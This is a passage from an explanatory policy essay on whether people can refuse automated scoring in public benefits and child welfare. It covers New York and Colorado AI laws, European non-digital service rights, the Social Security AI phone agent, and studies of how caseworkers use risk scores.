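At the state level, New York came close to guaranteeing human involvement in automated decisions by state agencies. Its LOADinG Act of December 2024 allowed certain uses only with "continued and operational meaningful human review", in the words of the original bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 9430--B*. It did not let people opt out, but an agency could not have left these decisions to software.

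The requirement never took effect. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, from a think tank that opposes the law's restrictions on automation, traces what happened to it:

| Date signed | Human review | Public workers whose jobs and duties the law protects from AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required | State employees |
| February 2025 | Repealed | State employees |
| December 2025 | Partly restored | Adds schools and public universities |
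| February 2026 | Repealed again | Adds counties, cities, towns and villages |

The last bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law, the education law* (2026), repeals the whole article on automated decisions by government agencies. The state's online code, in New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026), still listed that article in late February, set to expire in July 2028. The bill is probably the better guide, but a lawyer relying on either should check which parts are in force.

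The surviving protection for workers may indirectly help clients keep a human decision-maker. It bars public employers from transferring employees' current duties to an AI system, so a county whose caseworkers decide on emergency housing should not be able to hand that decision to a model. But the caseworker or her union, not the client, would normally enforce the rule, and it expires in July 2028. It also does little about a score that a caseworker consults before deciding, since she still performs the duty.

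The Manhattan Institute argues that the law will block improvements such as faster claims processing, even where nobody would lose a job. Clients do benefit from quick decisions. A right to ask for a person would have served them better than a general ban on transferring work, because clients who preferred the faster process could have chosen it.

New York also keeps an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, it covers systems that influence decisions on public benefits or child welfare. The inventory can show a person that an agency has such a system, but not whether the agency used it in their case.

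### Colorado: reasons and a second look from 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, due to start in February 2026, then postponed it to the end of June 2026. Governor Jared Polis approved a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original law had started, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The new act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to software that materially influences important decisions, including those on "essential government services and public benefits".

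If a contractor covered by the act uses a model to end a mother's childcare subsidy, the contractor must have given notice that it uses the model, though a prominent sign or web link is enough. Within 30 days of the decision, it must explain in plain language what part the model played and how she can find out more. She can correct wrong facts about herself, but not the score or prediction. She can ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence and have the power to change the decision, and must not simply default to the model's answer.

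This definition of human review is good, and stricter than many agencies would adopt on their own. But the contractor has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the mother can't sue under the act if the contractor refuses. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, and offenders get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

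She is less certain to have any of these rights if the county runs the model itself. The act imposes its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", and its definitions don't specify whether that includes a public agency. The reference to government services suggests that legislators had agencies in mind, but the test of commercial reasonableness suggests businesses.

Several of the systems that social services use may fall outside the act. It excludes tools that only summarise or draft material for a person to review, which would cover many AI transcription tools. It also excludes identity checks used to prevent fraud, which would cover much biometric matching, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. Idaho ran its budget formula in a spreadsheet, so a similar formula in Colorado might be exempt, depending on how much analysis a person had to do. Parents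 scored after a call to a child abuse hotline may get no protection, as under the EU's AI Act, because an investigation is not a benefit.

The attorney general must issue detailed rules by the day the act starts. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that a hearing on the draft would take place on 26 October. It also describes Connecticut's new AI law, which mainly covers hiring tools, companion chatbots, advanced models and synthetic content rather than public benefits. None of the three state laws gives a benefit applicant the right to choose a human decision-maker at the start.

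### Attempts to override state law

State protections may not last, because businesses and the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome.

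An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the president also asked for a bill that would. In June 2026, a federal bill to override Colorado's law was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). In the December order, the president asked that the legislation spare state laws on how state governments buy and use AI. On those terms, a rule like New York's would be less likely to be overridden than Colorado's, which also applies to businesses.

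The AI developer xAI brought the first legal challenge to Colorado, suing in April 2026 over the 2024 law, and Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended. It is uncertain how far the dispute will delay the new act. If a public agency cuts a Colorado resident's existing benefits, the resident could still demand notice and a hearing under the Constitution, which neither Congress nor the president can override by changing AI law.

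## Human alternatives: rules that require them, and how human decisions compare with scores

Few laws entitle people to have a human do the work of an AI system. But several European governments must keep a counter, a telephone line or paper letters available for people who can't or won't go online. These rules cover only how people communicate with an office, so software may still assess the answers on a paper form. Still, experience with them shows who gets to use an alternative once a government has promised one, and how well it works.

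### Brussels: a counter, a telephone and the post

In early 2024 Brussels legislators passed an ordinance that lets residents deal with public authorities online and requires those authorities to keep other means of contact available. *Arrêt n° 126/2025* (2025), a ruling by Belgium's Cour constitutionnelle (constitutional court), reproduces the text. Under Article 13, every authority must offer at least in-person reception, a telephone service and contact by post. It must publicise these services and keep opening hours that suit the people it serves. The first draft said "and/or" between reception and telephone, which would have let an authority offer only one of them. The legislators changed this to "and" after the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, questioned it.

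Brussels residents can ask to deal with a person simply because they prefer to, without proving that they can't use a computer. The Brussels authorities told the court that people can withdraw their consent to online communication at any time, and a guide from the Région de Bruxelles-Capitale promises users the widest possible choice of channels. Many residents need this option. Belgium's equality body told the court that half of people aged 55 to 74 have trouble with digital services.

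Article 13 lets an office replace the three routes with something else if the service is at least equivalent, and skip some duties if they would impose a disproportionate burden. Literacy, disability and anti-poverty groups and two trade unions feared that offices would use these exceptions to close their counters. Lire et Écrire, a literacy organisation that helped bring the case, said the groups and unions wanted to remove only the problematic parts of the article.

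In September 2025 the court rejected their challenge but read the exceptions narrowly. A substitute must be non-digital and at least as good as each route it replaces. Travelling offices might qualify, but video tutorials would not. An office that claims a disproportionate burden can drop some of the extra help, but it still has to provide the three routes or an equivalent. The Brussels authorities had argued that small administrations could not reasonably run all three routes, and the ruling leaves those administrations little room to save money.

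The quality of the service is less certain. According to official notes on the ordinance, it should be no worse than before digitisation, including in waiting times, but Article 13 sets no time limit. It also doesn't require offices to record how many people use each route or how long they wait, so a resident who suspects that the counter has become slower than the website will find that hard to prove.

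### France: another route for people who have tried and failed

In 2021 the French government required foreign students and some skilled workers to apply for residence permits online. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted in *Nos 452798, 452806, 454716* (2022) that the state can make an online service compulsory if people still have normal access to the public service and can exercise their rights. Residence cases are often complicated, and someone whose application goes unregistered can lose the right to stay or work. The court therefore required the government to help applicants, and to offer another way to apply if the design or operation of the website still stopped them.

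Suppose the website rejects a student's university certificate every time she uploads it. She must first ask the support service for help. If that fails, the prefecture, the state's local office, must accept her application another way. A classmate who can use the website but objects to it gets no alternative under the ruling. The court also rejected the argument that using applicants' data should require their consent or that they should be able to object to its use.

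The government took almost ten months to write the alternative into its rules. The new rule still had no practical effect in April 2023 because a further order was missing, according to *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023), a statement from the French human rights league (LDH). In June the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers' union, said in its own *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023) that most prefectures still weren't providing the required access to counters. Both organisations had brought the case, so they aren't neutral, but the ten-month delay is a matter of record.

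A weak alternative can also satisfy the authorities. The prefecture of Seine-Saint-Denis, near Paris, let people request appointments by post but said these requests had no priority. In a 2022 document, the Tribunal administratif de Montreuil still counted the post as an alternative to the website.

By 2026 the government had added a contact centre, local help points and the substitute route. The Conseil d'État's *Services publics* (2026), which announces a 5 May ruling, still describes serious faults. People renewing a permit often did not receive the temporary certificate that proves they can stay. Some bodies refused the certificate for benefits and housing because the regulations didn't list it. Applicants couldn't always correct a mistake or report a new address. The court gave the state six months to fix most of these problems, and a year to let people apply for more than one type of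 permit at a time. The substitute route had helped people submit an application, but many of the faults affected later steps.

### Denmark's exemptions and Poland's profiles

Since November 2014, residents of Denmark aged 15 and over have had to receive letters from public authorities in a digital mailbox unless they have an exemption. Accepted reasons include a disability, having no computer at home and difficulty with the language. People apply to their municipality, which then has to send them paper letters. Several hundred thousand people have an exemption. But preferring paper is not an accepted reason, and the cost of printing and posting letters gives the state an interest in keeping the number down. An exemption also changes only how a decision is delivered, so software can still make the decision itself.

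Poland offered jobseekers no such choice between 2014 and 2019. Its employment offices used a computer-based interview and registration details to place each unemployed person in one of three profiles, based on how far they seemed from finding work and how ready they were to look for it. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Jobseekers didn't know how the software scored their answers.

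Polish law made the profile a condition of being registered as unemployed, so people who refused it lost their registration and the public health insurance that came with it. This rule was much harsher than anything in the French or Danish systems, where people who can't get an alternative to the digital route can still use it.

Polish clerks were allowed to change a profile, but they changed fewer than one in a hundred. They had little time, and some worried about having to justify a change to their managers. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the data used for profiling in an act of parliament instead of a ministerial regulation, and the country abolished the profiles in 2019.

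| Place | Who can use another route | What the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels | Anyone | How they deal with the office |
| France (residence permits) | People the website has defeated, even with help | How they apply |
| Denmark | People with an accepted reason | How they receive letters |
| Poland, 2014 to 2019 | Nobody; refusal meant losing registration | Nothing |

### The US Social Security line: an AI agent answers first

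The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits. Since April 2025, callers to its national number have first reached an AI voice agent. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, by AARP, a large organisation for older Americans, reports that callers can try to get past the AI agent by saying "agent".

People who call Social Security can reach a person only from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, according to AARP's summer 2026 guide, *How to Get Help From Social Security by Phone or in Person*. They can also phone or visit a local office, though most visits need an appointment. The voice agent can handle a change of address or a request for a form, but anyone applying for a benefit by phone has to speak to an employee.

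If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call back and keeps the caller's place in the queue. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that the system tries to reach the caller three times and cancels any callback that staff haven't made by the end of the day. The caller then has to start again.

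The agency's October release, *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), gives an average answer time of 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026. That figure doesn't show how long most people wait for a person, because it leaves out the wait for a callback. The audit makes it possible to estimate the difference for the year before. Of the callers who reached an employee, about 28% had stayed on the line and 72% had taken a callback. In September 2025 the first group waited 19 minutes on average and the second 62. Using the whole year's shares:

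Counting callbacks as no wait: 0.28 × 19 + 0.72 × 0 ≈ 5 minutes

Counting the real wait: 0.28 × 19 + 0.72 × 62 ≈ 50 minutes

The agency's official figure for that month was 7 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold, but a caller who is at work an hour later may miss it. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) notes that critics call the published figures misleading. The Social Security Administration (2026) gave them more reason to say so in May, when it compared a recent average of 6.6 minutes with 42 minutes in fiscal 2024. According to the audit, the 42-minute figure was for that year's peak month.

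Service did improve. In the last six months of fiscal 2026, no callers got a busy signal. The voice agent answers many simple questions, which leaves staff more time for other callers. But extra staff also seem to have shortened the waits. The average answer time fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when about 1,000 employees a day from local offices began taking national calls, which left them unable to serve visitors on those days.

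The people who most need to get past the voice agent can find it difficult to do so. Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that some clients with mental health or cognitive problems need a trained person to help them explain what they want. The system had disconnected other clients after registering their question as answered. Dama also said the system had improved dramatically since its launch. In about 25 test calls by AARP, which it described as unscientific, the agent failed to answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. KFF Health News also heard complaints about canned, unrelated replies.

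The agency can't easily tell how many callers wanted a person and gave up. About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without service, but that number includes missed callbacks and busy signals as well as people who hung up in the queue. The survey after each call goes only to people who spoke to an employee, so someone the voice agent cut off would have to find the feedback form on the website. Even callers who reach an employee may not get their issue resolved. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a June survey of advocates and representatives, found that nearly half said they rarely or never resolved a client's issue with a single contact.

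### Do people decide better than the score?

A person who refuses a score also needs to know how good the human decision will be. The best evidence comes from child welfare, where staff at several American agencies have decided some cases with a score and others without one.

The best-known findings in favour of human judgement come from Allegheny County's hotline. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the technical fault in its screening tool to test staff's judgement. They worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. However, many of the errors were small, so the study can't show how often staff would catch a serious one.

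Another Carnegie Mellon team estimated that staff also narrowed the racial gap in investigations, from 20% under the scores alone to 9%. This is good evidence against letting the software decide alone, but if a parent refused to be scored, a worker would decide her case without a score. Experiments that withhold the score from some staff are more relevant to her choice.

*Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment on 4,681 cases that randomized whether a team could see a tool's score. When teams worked without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. Access to the tool halved these disparities. Staff decisions and scores can therefore each correct bias in the other.

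*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 reports in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more services to families in this group. Decisions in lower-risk cases changed little. Access to the score also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. A high-risk parent might therefore have a better chance of keeping her child at home if she could refuse the score, but the child might be in more danger.

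Effects across many counties look smaller. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states. After counties adopted risk scoring, confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1%, mainly among low-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Staff may have recorded fewer unjustified findings, or they may have missed some real maltreatment.

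### What caseworkers do with a score

Wildeman and three colleagues offer one explanation for such small effects. They analysed recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports of possible maltreatment. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see a score. Those teams discussed the report before looking at the score, so they had usually made up their minds by the time they saw it.

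The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed. In one, staff had planned to dismiss a report about a child with unexplained cuts, but a score of 16 led them to take their doubts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted them to alert colleagues who were already looking into the same child's situation. Otherwise, staff welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and explained away those that did not. For example, they dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Scores in the middle didn't help either, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

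The scores were not significantly linked to the decisions, so a parent who refused the score in this county would probably have got the same result. But the study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and staff knew that researchers were recording them. Some staff also dismissed scores because they wrongly assumed that the model used parents' criminal records.

### When human oversight fails

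Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. People often follow software when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Their presence can also make a flawed system look acceptable and give an agency someone to blame. Green proposes that agencies instead justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny.

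Poland's clerks fit this argument well. The Allegheny study partly contradicts it, because staff there did notice some wrong scores. If oversight failed in Douglas County, it failed in a different way. Staff there were so confident in their own judgement that the score rarely led them to reconsider.

Green's criticism applies more to human review than to a human alternative. A reviewer starts with a result that she may be reluctant to change, even when the client requested the review under British or EU rules on automated decisions. A worker who decides without ever seeing the score can't defer to it. That worker should have the same records and criteria as everyone else, unless the client has objected to the use of the records themselves.

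A caseworker may decide differently from a colleague. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even after controlling for the score and other features of the case. Two similar families could therefore get different decisions depending on who took the call. The workers could see the scores, and their decisions might have varied even more without them.

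An agency can reduce this variation without software by having two workers assess a sample of cases separately and discuss the differences. It should also publish how much the workers disagree, so clients know how much the result depends on luck.

### A three-week wait

Even a good human decision is of little use if it comes too late. Suppose a city gives emergency grants to tenants who are behind on their rent. Software answers applications the next day, but people who refuse it wait three weeks for a caseworker. If a woman applies on 1 March and chooses the caseworker, the caseworker won't reach her application until 22 March, a week after her eviction hearing. Both routes offer the same grant, but she may lose her home by refusing the software.

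The city also has a limited fund. On 2 March it has 300 grants left, and the software approves 20 a day, so the last one is awarded on 16 March. Six days later the caseworker finds that the woman qualifies, but no money is left.

It takes the caseworker only two hours to assess an application. The woman waits three weeks because 21 other people are ahead of her and the city pays for 14 hours of this work a week, enough for seven decisions:

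Wait = applications waiting / decisions per week = 21 / 7 = 3 weeks

The long wait comes from a staffing decision that the city can change. If seven new people choose this route each week, the caseworker keeps up with them but never reduces the backlog, so the wait stays at three weeks. Clearing the backlog would take a one-time 42 hours of extra work. After that, the city could answer most people within a day or two with the same 14 hours a week spread over five days, plus a little spare time for busy weeks.

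### Making the alternative equal

The city should put both groups in the same queue. When the woman applies, the city can set aside a grant for her until the caseworker decides, so that the software's awards don't use up the fund first. For a ranked list, such as one for housing, the agency needs a common way to compare need in addition to the date of application. The Seine-Saint-Denis prefecture made the mistake of offering a postal route and then giving it no priority.

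A reserved grant won't help if it arrives after the hearing. The city should promise a human decision by a deadline that suits the emergency, and make a provisional payment if it misses that deadline. The city could also make both routes take equally long by holding back the software's answers for three weeks, but that would hurt everyone. An agency that allocates places once a month can make all its decisions on the same day.

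Nobody should be able to hold the refusal against her. The city can record her choice in a separate log instead of her case file, but a missing score might still reveal it. In Douglas County, some reports had no score because they arrived after 5 p.m., and caseworkers guessed what the scores would have been. If an agency also withheld scores from some other files at random, a missing score would no longer reveal a refusal, and the agency could compare decisions made with and without the score.

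Agencies can evidently screen reports without a risk score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large American county whose computer system could display a score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones, and staff screened reports in both.

The caseworker also needs the authority to award the grant and enough time to understand the case. If she has to enter the woman's answers into a formula and accept the result, the only thing that changes for the woman is who asks the questions, much as in Allegheny County's self-report housing assessment. In Douglas County, teams spent between one and 40 minutes on each report, with an average of 12. If an agency allows only two minutes for every case, its decisions may be little better than guesses.

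The city should log offers and refusals, as councils could for AI note-taking, and record how long the people who refused waited and what they received. The number of refusals means little by itself. If seven people a week choose a caseworker when the wait is two days, and only one does when it is three weeks, the drop reflects the delay and doesn't show whether the other six trust the software.

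The count also helps the city plan its spending. Seven refusals a week require 14 hours of work. If the number rose to 56, the city would need 112 hours, or about three full-time caseworkers. A manager who has to find that money has a reason to keep the three-week wait, because it discourages refusals. The city should therefore set a maximum wait before it launches the software, and publish the actual waits for both routes.
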